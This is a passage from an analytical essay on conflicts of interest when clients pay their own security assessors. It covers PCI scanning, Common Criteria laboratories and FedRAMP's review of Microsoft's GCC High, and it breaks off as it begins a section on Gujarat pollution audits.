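The clearest change since then is that more shops need scans. Version 4.0 replaced the older standard on March 31, 2024, and its last requirements became mandatory a year later, according to Tenable's *PCI DSS v4.0 Overview*. Under the PCI Security Standards Council's *ASV Resource Guide* (2024), a shop that redirects customers to an outside payment provider now needs a passing scan every three months for the system hosting the redirecting page. The council explained that criminals were attacking such shops "at alarming rates". The change also gave scanning vendors more customers, but the attacks are enough to justify it.

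Wider use of scans doesn't make them stricter. The PCI Security Standards Council's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists new guidance on e-commerce and managing vulnerabilities among that year's publications, but no new edition of the scanning guide. No one seems to have published a repeat of the 2019 test. Scanners may detect much more today, so the old figures for missed faults could be badly out of date. But better detection alone wouldn't change the waivers, which depended on what vendors chose to enforce.

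The test would be fairly easy to repeat. In *BuggyCart*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao released the shop's code with eleven of the faults built in. Five of those are detectable from outside, and every PCI scanner missed all five in 2019. But vendors can also download the code and program their scanners to recognize it, so a new test would need to move the faults and add some that the vendors haven't seen.

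## Laboratories chosen and paid by the vendor: the Common Criteria

The scanner test cost its researchers $1,198, but testing a Common Criteria laboratory the same way would cost far more. In 2004 Jean Schaffer, then director of the US scheme, said a basic evaluation of a firewall or router cost $100,000 to $170,000 and took four to six months, according to Shostack + Friends Blog's *Common Criteria*. Evaluating an operating system cost $300,000 to $750,000 and took one to two years. No one seems to have sent these laboratories a product with planted faults. The evidence about them comes from flaws that outsiders found in certified products, from people in the trade and from public documents.

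### Why a vendor might want an easy laboratory

Murdoch and colleagues argue that vendors will favour a laboratory that asks fewer questions or finishes sooner. The government certifier's review and the threat of losing a licence are meant to prevent this. These safeguards work only if the certifier can recognize poor work from the report and the laboratory believes the certifier would act.

Some people in the field said vendors did shop around for laboratories. In 2007 Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, told Route Fifty for its article *Under attack* that vendors were "walking down the street to a second evaluator" when the first refused them. He insisted that this was not hypothetical, but named no vendor or laboratory. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, added that some foreign laboratories were making a fortune because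 they were easier than American ones. Member countries recognize each other's certificates up to a certain level, so vendors can also shop between countries.

In a textbook chapter, *System Evaluation and Assurance* (2008), Ross Anderson, a co-author of the 2012 critique, describes a dispute over tachographs, the devices that record lorry drivers' hours. In the late 1990s the French government backed a smartcard design that the British and German governments considered insecure. The French wrote a relaxed protection profile and had a British laboratory evaluate it. By Anderson's account, the laboratory was an army software company that knew nothing about smartcards. The British government could have challenged the evaluation, but that would have undermined confidence in its own laboratories, and it let the matter go.

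If that account is right, the supervisor also had a conflict of interest, because punishing a laboratory casts doubt on every certificate based on its work, including those the government has already signed. The case is weaker evidence of how often laboratories are lenient, since Anderson admits he is called in only when things go wrong.

### Has a laboratory lost its licence?

In 2012, Murdoch and colleagues knew of no laboratory whose licence had been revoked, and no withdrawal for lax work seems to have become public since. However, the United States has introduced a clearer procedure for suspending laboratories.

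Under NIST's *NVLAP Lab Bulletin LB-107-2018* (2018), the US certifier, NIAP, gives laboratories penalty points. It gives one point for a project-management failure, such as an out-of-date schedule; three for a technicality, such as a missing document; and five for a security-related fault or an inaccurate representation of a product. A laboratory that receives 12 points in a two-year accreditation period loses its accreditation for Common Criteria testing until it meets the terms for reinstatement.

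Under these weights, a laboratory that misrepresents two products in two years has 10 points and can keep operating, while one that submits four incomplete reports has 12 and faces suspension. The points expire at the end of each period. NIAP reports them to the accreditation programme every month, but the bulletin doesn't provide for publishing them, so a buyer can't tell a laboratory with 11 points from one with none.

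The lack of a known suspension could mean that American laboratories do good work or that reviewers rarely detect bad work. Patel (2026), a former evaluator at an American laboratory, explains in *SoK* why some results are hard to check from the record. If an evaluator types a wrong password to see whether a router rejects it, the recorded network traffic shows an encrypted exchange and a closed connection, but not why the connection closed. The reviewer therefore has to rely partly on the evaluator's notes. In the earlier model, this reliance lowers the chance of discovering bad work, however severe the penalty.

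More government control over laboratories has its own risk, because a laboratory that fears for its licence has a reason to please whoever grants it. Anderson describes a trial of encryption software in Britain's National Health Service. GCHQ, the intelligence agency that supervised British laboratories, wanted a product that would give the authorities access to the keys. A £3,000 Danish product without that feature worked, while a £100,000 British one with it produced nothing usable. A firm with a laboratory licence then reported the opposite. Anderson suspects that the firm wrote what GCHQ wanted to read, but offers no proof.

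### The card terminal and the paperclip

The best-known embarrassment for the Common Criteria involved a terminal for entering shoppers' PINs that had never completed the process. The protection profile required terminals to resist an added tapping device, and according to Anderson and Fuloria, tampering with a single terminal was supposed to cost at least $25,000.

Murdoch, Anderson and their colleague Saar Drimer examined one model, the Ingenico i3300. A criminal could cut a small hole in the case and use a paperclip to tap a line that carried PINs and card details unencrypted. A compartment at the back had room to hide the tapping device. Criminals were using similar attacks before the researchers published theirs in 2008.

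The i3300 and several other terminals were advertised as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation. The researchers were refused the certification report and couldn't find out which laboratory had done the work. They later learned that a licensed laboratory had evaluated the terminal under a scheme run by APACS, the British banks' trade body, which kept the results and the laboratory's name confidential. No government certifier had taken part. APACS called such terminals "evaluated" rather than "certified", and GCHQ replied that it was not responsible for evaluations that hadn't been registered with it. Visa had approved the terminals separately and refused to withdraw its approval.

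The distinction still confuses people. Patel, who has worked as an evaluator, calls the terminal "certified".

The case is good evidence for the value of review by a certifier. The failure can't be blamed on the full scheme, because this process left out that review, which is the scheme's main safeguard. In the full scheme, a certifier would have read the report and published its own, naming the laboratory. Here, nobody outside could identify the laboratory, so it had little to fear from a lenient finding, and no certifier could threaten its licence over work the certifier had never seen.

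But a certifier might not have caught the flaw either, because the laboratory's report wouldn't have mentioned the paperclip if the laboratory never thought of it. Publishing the report would probably have helped more, because outside experts could have seen what the laboratory had tried. Anderson also considered the profile impossible to meet. If he was right, an honest laboratory would have had to fail every terminal, and the banks would have learned that they were asking for something the industry couldn't build.

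### How a correct certificate can say very little

The vendor writes the security target, which defines the part of the product that the laboratory evaluates. A vendor can therefore limit the evaluation to parts that should pass easily, so it doesn't need a lenient laboratory.

Patel describes how a vendor can narrow this boundary by leaving out components that customers depend on or by assigning a security function to the product's environment. For example, the vendor may state in the security target that the customer's own directory server handles logins. The laboratory then assumes that logins are secure instead of testing them. Each such decision may be reasonable, but enough of them leave the laboratory little to evaluate.

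Operating systems are a well-known example. According to Anderson, Windows and Linux were typically evaluated as workstations with no network connection or removable media, so the certificate meant little more than that login and file permissions worked. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) notes that a certified version of Windows that Shapiro analysed also assumed well-managed users with no hostile intent.

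This is a failure of scope rather than leniency, because the laboratory may have tested everything inside the boundary correctly. Changing who pays would not solve the problem, since a stricter laboratory paid by someone else would reach the same verdict on the same target. Under the Orange Book, which predates the Common Criteria, the government's own evaluators gave Windows NT a rating that applied only to workstations without disks.

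Sometimes the gap is in the profile itself. Smartcard vendors lobbied for European laws that recognized electronic signatures made with their cards. The profiles covered the card but not the PC that shows users what they are signing, so malware on the PC could get a certified card to sign a different document. Anderson and Fuloria blame the vendors' lobbying. If they are right, this case is closer to a captured standard.

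An evaluation's scope is easier to check than a laboratory's leniency, because the security target is public. But few buyers read it, and marketing can make a narrow certificate sound broad. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Oracle advertised its products as "Unbreakable" and pointed to its fourteen security evaluations, but researchers soon found ways to break the products' security.

Certifiers can also object to a narrow boundary. Patel found a published security target in which, according to its revision history, the vendor widened the boundary in response to the certifier's comments. This is a small piece of evidence that government review can improve an evaluation before certification.

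### Everybody passed

Schaffer also announced in 2004 that every product evaluated under the US scheme had been approved. The testing had removed exploitable flaws from 30% of them and added or extended security features in about 40%.

As with other assessments, the pass rate is a poor measure of leniency, because a vendor can fix its product before the final report. Shostack + Friends Blog points out that the public sees only that report. A count of approved products may also leave out products that dropped out during evaluation. NIST's bulletin mentions evaluations that were terminated.

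The 30% is more informative, but it's hard to judge without knowing how many products had exploitable flaws before evaluation. If half did, the laboratories found something in 60% of the flawed products, but if 90% did, they found something in only a third. They may also have missed other flaws in the products they improved. The figures come from an official defending the scheme, and they don't show whether any missed flaws were due to weak incentives or weak methods. They are still evidence against the view that evaluation was only paperwork.

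### Known flaws and unknown ones

In a later, much larger study, Janovsky and colleagues collected 1,631 active and 3,725 archived Common Criteria certificates. They wrote software to match the certified products to a US government database of publicly known vulnerabilities, and found at least one vulnerability for 88 of the active certificates and 274 of the archived ones. These are probably undercounts, since many products have no matching database entry.

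About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public only after certification. The laboratory couldn't have looked those up, although a deeper test might have found some of them. They suggest limits of knowledge or method and provide little evidence about incentives.

The other 41% were public before the certification date. This looks worse, because even a basic evaluation includes a search for known flaws, and missing one would suggest poor method or leniency. But the software compared product names and version numbers, and 11% of the matches that the researchers checked were wrong. A vendor could also have fixed a flaw before the evaluation, or the flaw could have been outside the part of the product that was evaluated. One case is harder to explain in these ways, because the vendor issued an update three years after certification to fix three vulnerabilities that had been public before it.

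The study also found that products evaluated to higher assurance levels tended to have less severe vulnerabilities, but barely fewer. Average severity had a correlation of −0.28 with the overall assurance level and −0.34 with the depth of the vulnerability analysis. Deeper evaluation may prevent serious flaws, or careful vendors may choose higher levels.

The study didn't compare laboratories, so it doesn't test whether paying a laboratory makes it lenient. But its software extracts laboratory names from the documents, so a researcher could find vendors that changed laboratories and check whether their later products had more vulnerabilities that were public before certification. That would be much better evidence about laboratory shopping than Shapiro's remark.

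### ROCA and EUCLEAK

Janovsky and colleagues left smartcards out of these statistics because that industry seldom reports flaws to the public database. Even evaluations at high levels missed two flaws in chips made by Infineon, a German manufacturer.

Researchers disclosed the first, called ROCA, in 2017. The chips generated RSA keys, which protect signatures and encrypted messages, but the keys had a hidden mathematical pattern that let attackers work out some private keys from the public ones. The flaw affected Estonia's national identity cards, and the German and French schemes had both certified products that contained it.

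Patel attributes the failure to catch ROCA to the limits of knowledge at the time, since the evaluations were supposed to cover highly capable attackers but missed a flaw that new cryptanalysis revealed. That seems mostly right, and because the flaw passed through two national schemes, one lenient laboratory is an unlikely explanation. The evaluation method may also be partly at fault, because evaluators at high assurance levels can study the design, and a cryptographer should have examined such an unusual way of generating keys.

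The certificates were not much help after the discovery either. In June 2017 an incident memo went to all EU members, but it named a company that built products on the chip rather than the chip's manufacturer. Estonia's government learned only in September that its cards were affected, shortly before local elections in which people could use the cards to vote online.

The second flaw, EUCLEAK, is harder to excuse. In 2024 Thomas Roche of the French security firm NinjaLab showed that an attacker with physical access to certain YubiKeys, small devices for secure logins, could extract a secret key by measuring their electromagnetic signals. The time Infineon's software took to do one calculation varied slightly with a secret value. By Roche's count, the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 high-level evaluations.

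Cryptographers had known about timing leaks since the 1990s, and laboratories that evaluate smartcards test for them, so EUCLEAK suggests a problem with the evaluators' method more than a gap in their knowledge. The 80 evaluations did not each examine the calculation afresh, because when a vendor builds a product on a certified chip, the laboratory can reuse results from the chip's evaluation. One early mistake can then carry over into dozens of certificates. Incentives may also matter, since no vendor wants to pay to reopen a question that an earlier certificate has settled. There is no sign that a laboratory noticed the leak and kept quiet.

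### What vendors and laboratories reply

Mary Ann Davidson, then Oracle's chief security officer, defended the system in a GCN interview titled *Mary Ann Davidson*. Davidson argued that without a third party, customers would have only the vendor's word that a product was secure. Davidson said the national scheme, not the laboratory, had the final say and would scrutinize substandard work. Davidson also recalled that vendors used to have the same product evaluated separately in several countries.

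When asked about shopping for a favourable result, Davidson said that vendors generally chose laboratories for expertise and cost. Oracle mostly used British and German laboratories, which knew its software better. Expertise is a sensible reason, since a laboratory that has to learn a large database from scratch will waste time and probably miss things. But a laboratory that specializes in one vendor's products may come to depend on that vendor, and outsiders may not be able to tell whether the vendor chose it for expertise or for leniency.

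Gerald Krummeck, who headed the German laboratory of the assessment firm atsec, was more worried about attempts to remove the evaluator's judgement. In atsec's *Programming the Evaluation Robot*, Krummeck objected to profiles so specific that evaluators would only work through a checklist, arguing that products differ too much for that and that nobody would want a doctor who could diagnose only the diseases on a list. Krummeck wanted evaluators to explain their verdicts so that others could challenge them, and certifiers to supervise laboratories and ban charlatans.

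A laboratory that sells expert judgement has a commercial reason to dislike checklists. Still, Krummeck's proposal addresses part of the 2012 critique, because it combines discretion with reasons that a reviewer can check. It would work only if certifiers were willing to impose the bans.

### Fixed tests leave less room for leniency

The United States has largely done what Krummeck feared. It dropped the graded assurance levels in favour of "exact conformance", under which every product in a category must meet the same profile, no more and no less. Each profile includes prescribed tests. If a vendor claims that its device supports twelve encryption options, the evaluator tries each one and may find that only nine work.

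This limits the vendor's control over scope, because the vendor can't drop an inconvenient requirement from its security target. It also makes a lenient finding easier to prove. But it gives more influence to whoever writes the profile, and both laboratories and vendors help write it.

Fixed tests also have gaps. Patel explains that evaluators test each requirement separately, so they can miss flaws that appear only when two features interact. Some tests are easy to run when the evaluator's computer contacts the device but awkward when the device has to start the connection. Evaluators test the second case less thoroughly, and the certificate doesn't show this difference in coverage.

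The evaluator has the most discretion in the vulnerability analysis. In US evaluations this means searching public sources for known flaws, then testing whether an attacker with limited time and ordinary equipment could exploit them. No instruction can tell an evaluator how to find an unknown flaw, so the depth depends on skill, curiosity and the time left. Patel expects commercial pressure to matter here. This is plausible, but it isn't independent evidence, because Patel cites Murdoch, Anderson and Fuloria for it and admits to little hands-on experience of this part of the work.

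### Supervision under the EU scheme

The European Union's scheme, EUCC, keeps the Common Criteria and vendor-paid laboratories but changes some of the checks around them. Under its rules, the vendor should document how customers will use the product and what the risks are, so that the assessor can judge whether the chosen assurance level is suitable. A vendor that wants a light evaluation for a product with a high-risk use should therefore have to justify it. Protection profiles must also be evaluated and certified separately from any product, and the rules restrict who may certify them.

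Before EUCC, the certification body had to make sure that laboratories were competent, according to a 2017 report by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. France now splits this job for demanding evaluations. Its accreditation body, Cofrac, examines the laboratory, but Cofrac's *Exigences spécifiques pour les essais en vue de l'évaluation de la cybersécurité* leaves assessment of the skills needed for the three highest levels of vulnerability analysis to ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency. Under ANSSI's *Licensing of evaluation facilities*, the agency's licence also serves as the authorization for EUCC's "high" assurance level. ANSSI also issued the first EUCC certificates, after evaluations by the laboratory SERMA (Security Informed, 2025). ANSSI therefore sees the finished work of laboratories whose skills it has judged, which should help it notice if the quality of their work declines.

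Other parts of the scheme could weaken supervision. The EU rules allow the same body to evaluate and certify a product in some cases. Colleagues of the evaluator then do the second check, and their employer also wants to keep the client. Private companies can act as certifiers too. atsec's *Common Criteria Product Certification* describes the firm's accredited certification body in Sweden, and atsec's *Reflections on security assurance* lists Sweden among the five countries where the firm works as a Common Criteria laboratory. Nothing suggests that atsec has been lenient in either role. But where private certifiers compete, a vendor can choose its certifier as well as its laboratory, so the pressure that Murdoch and colleagues saw on laboratories could also affect the certifiers who are supposed to check them.

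## When the supervisor also needs the certificate: FedRAMP and Microsoft's government cloud

FedRAMP is a government programme, so unlike a private certifier it doesn't have to compete for vendors. But agencies can start using a cloud service while FedRAMP is still reviewing it, and after a few years the government may need the certificate as much as the provider does. In March 2026, ProPublica described such a case involving Microsoft's Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), a set of Office 365 services for sensitive government data. Its report drew on internal memos, emails and meeting minutes, and on interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

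### What FedRAMP asks of its assessors

FedRAMP's *300-0*, a training course that predates the 2026 rules, explains how a firm became a 3PAO. The firm had to spend a year in the accreditation body's inspection programme, and a team of its staff had to pass a practical exercise. Each assessment needed a senior assessor, a junior assessor and a penetration tester to try to break into the system. FedRAMP accepted both type A and the less strict type C inspection bodies, so its own limits on advice mattered more. In the course, FedRAMP told firms not to assess a system they had consulted on. It gave no end date for this restriction, whereas the ban in the 2026 rules lasts two years.

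According to a FedRAMP help page, agencies on the older agency path could even use an assessor that FedRAMP hadn't recognized, as long as they vouched for the firm's independence.

FedRAMP's 2026 recognition rules also set performance standards. Most concern complete documents, accurate testing and punctual delivery, which a reviewer can check. Another requires assessments "not influenced by provider demands", which is much harder to check because a provider can make its demands in private.

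The training course describes three levels of discipline. For minor deficiencies, FedRAMP calls the firm to a meeting and demands a corrective action plan within ten business days. For repeated problems, it marks the firm "in remediation" on its public marketplace and accepts no new work from it until FedRAMP's director approves a plan. For severe failures, it revokes the firm's recognition and excludes it from the programme for at least a year.

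Remediation can delay the firm's work for all its clients, so the loss from being caught (L in the earlier model) could be large. But it also delays clients that did nothing wrong and the agencies waiting for their services, which gives FedRAMP a reason to use the penalty sparingly.

A conditional recommendation is one of the grounds for remediation. An assessor had to tell the government clearly whether to authorize a service. Clear verdicts are easier to use, but this rule gave assessors a reason to leave their doubts out of the report when they had seen only part of a system.

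Discipline didn't solve the quality problem. *RFC-0002*, FedRAMP's proposal to revise the rules for assessors, describes a meeting with them in the 2024 fiscal year. FedRAMP complained that poor documentation and testing in reports kept forcing providers to resubmit their packages, and the assessors complained about the cost of training junior staff. The resulting proposal added a practical test for penetration testers, but it dropped the certification requirement for junior assessors and cut annual training from 32 hours to 24. Assessors therefore had a conflict of interest, because they helped loosen the rules for their own staff. In return, FedRAMP wanted the training to focus on faults it kept finding. The first topic on its list included diagrams of how data flows through a system, the same kind of document that held up GCC High for years.

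### Five years of review

The Justice Department was the first agency to approve GCC High. An assessor hired by Microsoft examined the service, and the department then did its own evaluation. In early 2020 Melinda Rogers, the department's deputy chief information officer, made the approval official. GCC High then appeared on FedRAMP's marketplace as "in process", which was good advertising for Microsoft. The application reached FedRAMP in April.

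The reviewers asked for data-flow diagrams showing how information travels between servers and where encryption protects it. Microsoft said drawing them for every service was too difficult, so the reviewers asked it to start with Exchange Online, the email service. Months later, Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that left out where data is encrypted and decrypted along the route. FedRAMP supplied a template, but Microsoft's diagrams still lacked the detail it wanted. Members of the FedRAMP team told ProPublica that Amazon and Google routinely provided that level of detail.

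John Bergin, Microsoft's main contact with the government, said there was no standard for such diagrams, so something was always missing. The template weakens that defence, though a template isn't a written requirement. Microsoft may also have been unable, rather than unwilling, to produce the diagrams. Two people who had helped build cloud services for federal customers said that Microsoft's engineers had struggled to map its products, which rest partly on decades-old code. Inability would hardly be more reassuring to an agency, because a provider that can't trace its data will find it hard to prove that encryption protects the whole route.

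In the summer of 2023, Chinese state hackers stole government emails from GCC, a cheaper Microsoft service that FedRAMP had already authorized. After a call from the White House, FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, believed it would support him if he stood firm. In October he ended the review of GCC High and told Microsoft it would have to start again. His staff had held 18 technical sessions with the company. They had spent 480 hours reviewing a product made up of many services, equal to twelve working weeks for one person, over more than three years.

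The two sides met that December. Bergin argued that FedRAMP should essentially accept the findings of the assessor and the Justice Department, and Rogers, by then the department's chief information officer, supported him. Bergin later told ProPublica that if FedRAMP decides who the auditors are and then rejects their answers, the problem isn't Microsoft's. He had a point, since FedRAMP was responsible for supervising the assessor. But FedRAMP's recognition of an assessor shows only that the firm is able to do the work, and a reviewer who had to accept every result couldn't check whether the firm had done it well.

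In the summer of 2024 a new director, Pete Waterman, restarted the review with a new team, which put the diagrams aside and examined other evidence from Microsoft. The team got through only two services, Exchange Online and Teams, but found fundamental problems, including with vulnerability scanning and the prompt repair of vulnerabilities. In its summary, the team reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture" and warned that a refusal would affect several agencies already using GCC High. On December 26, 2024, FedRAMP authorized the service, with conditions for continued oversight and a cover report that described the service's deficiencies and unknown risks.

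Microsoft told ProPublica that it had provided "comprehensive documentation" throughout and had never received the team's critical feedback. In *Built on Trust*, the company's public reply, Microsoft vice president Lorimer (2026) calls the reporting flawed and the review exhaustive, and adds that authorizations normally come with a plan for fixing the remaining problems. ProPublica agrees that conditions are common. But it was unusual to grant a conditional authorization when the reviewers had worked through only two services and lacked confidence in the system as a whole, and Lorimer doesn't address that.

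### What the assessors reportedly said in private

FedRAMP knew that assessors might be reluctant to report problems to a client who was paying them. According to ProPublica, it encouraged assessors to tell its reviewers in confidence about problems they were unwilling to raise with the client or put in an official report. A former reviewer said that Coalfire and Kratos, two assessors hired by Microsoft, did this in 2020. Both reportedly admitted that it was "difficult to impossible" to get the information they needed for a proper assessment.

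Kratos, which had replaced Coalfire, stands by its official assessment and its recommendation of GCC High. It denies that it would ever approve a product it couldn't fully vet, and says Microsoft submitted all the diagrams FedRAMP required. It describes its discussions with FedRAMP as collaboration and rejects the term "backchanneling". Coalfire declined to respond. Microsoft says it wasn't aware of any backchannel and that its openness made one unnecessary.

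The channel makes sense as a safeguard because a client can't punish an assessor for a warning the client never hears about. People who had worked with FedRAMP told ProPublica that the channel revealed problems the government might otherwise have missed.

The drawback is that only FedRAMP hears the warning. An agency considering GCC High could read the official assessment and its favourable recommendation, but presumably not the private remarks. Warning FedRAMP privately could even make a favourable report safer to write, because the assessor can later say that it hid nothing from its supervisor. The warning gave Kratos little protection, though. FedRAMP put the firm on a corrective action plan because it thought Kratos should push back harder against Microsoft. Kratos disagreed with the decision but gave some of its assessors more training.

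If the former reviewer is right, the channel was a safeguard, but it also showed that the official reports were incomplete. It would also be unusually direct evidence of the client-pays conflict, since the same firms gave a more negative account when the client wasn't listening.

There are more innocent explanations. An assessor might complain that information is hard to get and still get enough in the end. FedRAMP's own rules may also have discouraged assessors from putting doubts in writing. The training course that made conditional recommendations a ground for remediation dates from after 2020, but if a similar rule already applied, an assessor with half the evidence had to give an unconditional yes or no, and a no could have lost it the client.

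An inspector general could probably settle the question by comparing the assessors' reports with the reviewers' notes from 2020. According to Lorimer, agency chief information officers can already get the complete package through FedRAMP. If the reports described the missing information as a limitation, the private remarks added little; otherwise, the agencies relied on a more favorable account than FedRAMP heard.

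The General Services Administration (GSA), which houses FedRAMP, told ProPublica that the system creates no inherent conflict of interest for auditors who meet ethical and contractual expectations. But auditors can meet those expectations and still have a conflict of interest. GSA makes a stronger point when it says that assessors should state problems in formal findings so that the provider can fix them, which would also let agencies see them. However, assessors reportedly used the channel for problems they were unwilling to write down, so telling them to write formal findings won't help much unless those who do are protected.

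### Why FedRAMP said yes

The client-pays conflict can't explain the authorization by itself. It may have contributed to a favourable report, and so perhaps to the Justice Department's approval in 2020. But FedRAMP's reviewers noticed the missing information themselves and spent years asking for it. A stricter report from Kratos would have helped them in the argument with Microsoft but given them little new information. The missing information explains why the review took so long, but it would normally be a reason to refuse, as Conrad did in 2023.

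The best-documented cause is that agencies were already using the product, which the review team recorded as a reason. To see why this matters, consider an example with invented numbers. Suppose an agency thinks GCC High is worth $2 million more than the next best service, but expects GCC High's security weaknesses to cost $5 million. The agency should choose the other service. If it has already moved to GCC High and leaving would cost $10 million, it should stay unless it expects the weaknesses to cost more than $12 million.

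The Justice Department could therefore have been right to keep GCC High even if another agency would have been wrong to adopt it, but both agencies see the same certificate. Letting existing users continue without authorizing the product for everyone else would have separated the two decisions. Instead, FedRAMP relied on its cover report to warn new users.

Existing use isn't the whole explanation either, since agencies were already using GCC High when Conrad ended the review. Pressure on FedRAMP grew afterwards. A Justice Department official told ProPublica that Bergin had urged the department to "throw around our weight". Pentagon officials called about the delay because defence contractors that used GCC High feared they were breaking the rules. Rogers also kept pressing for a decision. She had a stake in it because she had approved the product and would probably have been blamed for a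 serious breach. She maintains, through Microsoft, that FedRAMP's approach was misguided and wrongly dismissed her department's extensive evaluations.

FedRAMP's small staff contributed to the authorization earlier in the process. It couldn't keep up with demand, so many agencies did their own reviews, which let products spread before FedRAMP had judged them. The Trump administration's cuts came after the authorization, so they can't have caused it. But they left FedRAMP with roughly two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade, so it has fewer people to check whether Microsoft meets the conditions.

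Microsoft also hired two Justice Department officials after they left government. Rogers joined in 2025. Lisa Monaco, deputy attorney general until January 2025, became the company's president of global affairs. Monaco had launched the department's campaign against contractors that misrepresent their cybersecurity. Microsoft says there was "absolutely no connection" between Rogers's hiring and the GCC High decisions, that both hires complied with the ethics rules, and that Monaco doesn't work on federal contracts. The hope of a future job can influence an official, but ProPublica reports no evidence that either discussed one before the authorization. Rogers had supported GCC High since 2020, and a simpler explanation for her position is that she was defending her own decision.

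### A manager accused of deceiving assessors

In the GCC High case, the assessors reportedly knew that they lacked information. In a separate case, federal prosecutors accuse Danielle Hillmer, a former manager at the consulting company Accenture, of hiding the truth from assessors. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced her indictment on charges of major government fraud, wire fraud and obstruction of a federal audit, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOJ Charges Former Executive in Criminal Case Alleging Cybersecurity Compliance Fraud*. Wilson Sonsini's *DOJ Indicts Former Senior Manager of Federal Contractor over Alleged Misrepresentations* (2026) lists the Army, the State Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs among her employer's cloud customers.

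The charges cover March 2020 to November 2021. Prosecutors allege that Hillmer hid the platform's deficiencies from its third-party assessors and told others to conceal the "true state of the system" during demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors haven't charged Accenture, which says it reported the matter to the government itself. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public record of a trial, change of plea or dismissal.

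If the allegations are true, someone at the client deceived the assessors, and paying them differently would probably not have prevented it, but better access to the system might have. In its 2026 assessment rules, FedRAMP tells assessors to examine security measures at a technical level, including the code where appropriate, and not just documents or screenshots. That makes a staged demonstration less useful, though a determined manager could still limit what the assessor sees.

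ProPublica found no public sign of a similar case against Microsoft or anyone involved in authorizing GCC High. The Justice Department would normally decide whether to bring one, but it had approved, used and defended the product, so it would have a conflict of interest whether or not there is anything to prosecute.

### Whether agencies read the warnings

FedRAMP's cover report advised agencies to review the GCC High package carefully. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has repeatedly found weaknesses in how agencies handle such work. GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* (2019) found that none of the four agencies it studied closely had fully implemented key elements of the authorization process. Of the 24 agencies it surveyed, 15 didn't always use FedRAMP.

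According to ProPublica, GAO also found that some agencies' reviews were poor, and FedRAMP had authorized many of those packages despite missing details. FedRAMP then became stricter with new applications, around the time GCC High arrived. Microsoft may therefore have faced tougher questions than earlier applicants, although a reviewer told the Justice Department that FedRAMP was asking only for what it had asked of every other provider.

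Microsoft wasn't the only provider with incomplete paperwork. ExecutiveGov (2024) notes from GAO's audit that some providers had failed to submit complete documentation. The audit, *Cloud Security* (2024), also found that authorizations rose by 60% between 2019 and 2023.

GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026) has the most relevant findings for GCC High. It examined two cloud systems at each of four agencies and found that the agencies fully carried out continuous monitoring for only three of the eight. They also didn't always review the security reports providers sent them. The sample is small and GAO doesn't name the systems, so the results can't show how agencies handle GCC High. But they give reason to doubt any approach that certifies a service with warnings and leaves agencies to act on them.

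### What 20x changes

GSA announced the FedRAMP 20x reform in March 2025, aiming to cut authorization times by up to half, mainly through automation. FedRAMP made it widely available in June 2026. In *Time for a Change*, Crowell & Moring expects authorizations under the older system to stop by the end of 2028.

FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules* explains that, under the FedRAMP Authorization Act, the programme is no longer expected to rely on third-party assessment by default. The Act directs FedRAMP to do the assessing and allows it to use independent assessors to help. But ExecutiveGov reports that FedRAMP had depended on agencies' reviews because it lacked the staff and money to evaluate every assessment itself. 20x is supposed to make initial reviews small enough for FedRAMP to handle some of them itself.

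For a case like GCC High, the most useful change could be that assessors on the program path no longer make an overall recommendation. In its guidance, FedRAMP asks assessors to report where a security measure "failed, lacked support, or remained disputed". An assessor that can't find out where encryption happens can say so without having to approve or reject the product. Agencies would then get the information that reportedly went through the private channel. But the provider still chooses and pays the assessor, so the assessor has a reason to understate a serious gap.

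FedRAMP also expects the assessor to take part in FedRAMP's own assessment and explain any concerns. According to FedRAMP, the provider takes part too, so Coalfire and Kratos would have had an official opportunity to describe their difficulties, but with Microsoft present. The 2026 rules for assessors don't provide for confidential warnings.

Another instruction abolishes "ghost rules", demands that nobody can trace to a written requirement. This partly addresses Bergin's complaint about the diagrams, because a provider can find out in advance what it has to supply. But it could also make it harder for an assessor to insist on something important that the rule-writers forgot.

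Automation replaces some of the documents with continuous checks. Under FedRAMP's certification rules, a provider seeking 20x certification in class C needs at least two automated checks for each "key security indicator", a security outcome the service must achieve, and class D requires four. These checks can reveal problems that appear after the assessor leaves. But the provider builds them, and a check that examines the wrong servers could report success every day. The assessor therefore has to test the checks as well as read the results.

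The entry level, class A, doesn't require a FedRAMP assessment. A provider can instead use a recent SOC 2 Type II report, in which an auditor describes how the provider's controls worked over a period of time. The provider normally pays for that report too.

It is less clear who now decides whether a service is safe. A 2024 White House memo said FedRAMP must be able to conduct rigorous reviews and assess complex encryption schemes. GSA has since told ProPublica that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough", but to make sure agencies have enough information to decide. A service could be certified and used without anyone having judged its overall security if the assessor makes no recommendation, FedRAMP checks only that the information is adequate, and the agency doesn't read it closely.

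FedRAMP still enforces some rules strictly. In the summer of 2026, it tested whether providers answered messages sent to their security inboxes. Providers that didn't reply had until August 4 to submit a corrective action plan, or FedRAMP would revoke their certification the next day (FedRAMP, 2026). An unanswered email is much easier to prove than a flaw in encryption, so the test reveals little about FedRAMP's technical reviews. But carrying out the threat would mean revoking the certification of some services that government agencies were already using.

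## What happens when assessors are chosen, paid or rechecked differently

In all three security schemes, the client picks and pays the assessor, so researchers have little to compare that arrangement with. FedRAMP assesses a few services itself, but these probably differ from the rest. The best evidence on what happens when someone else chooses or pays the assessor comes from other fields, especially pollution audits and city budgets.

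### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, a court order in the Indian state of Gujarat had required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid a private auditor, which visited three times a year, measured pollution in the factory's smoke and waste water, and reported to the factory and the state's pollution control board. The board recertified auditors every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certification.

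Hardly anyone trusted the audit results. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, then roughly $800. But the plants in their sample, most of which made textiles, reported paying only 24,000 rupees on average, and people in the trade said that 10,000 could buy a report. At those prices, some auditors probably invented readings instead of taking them.

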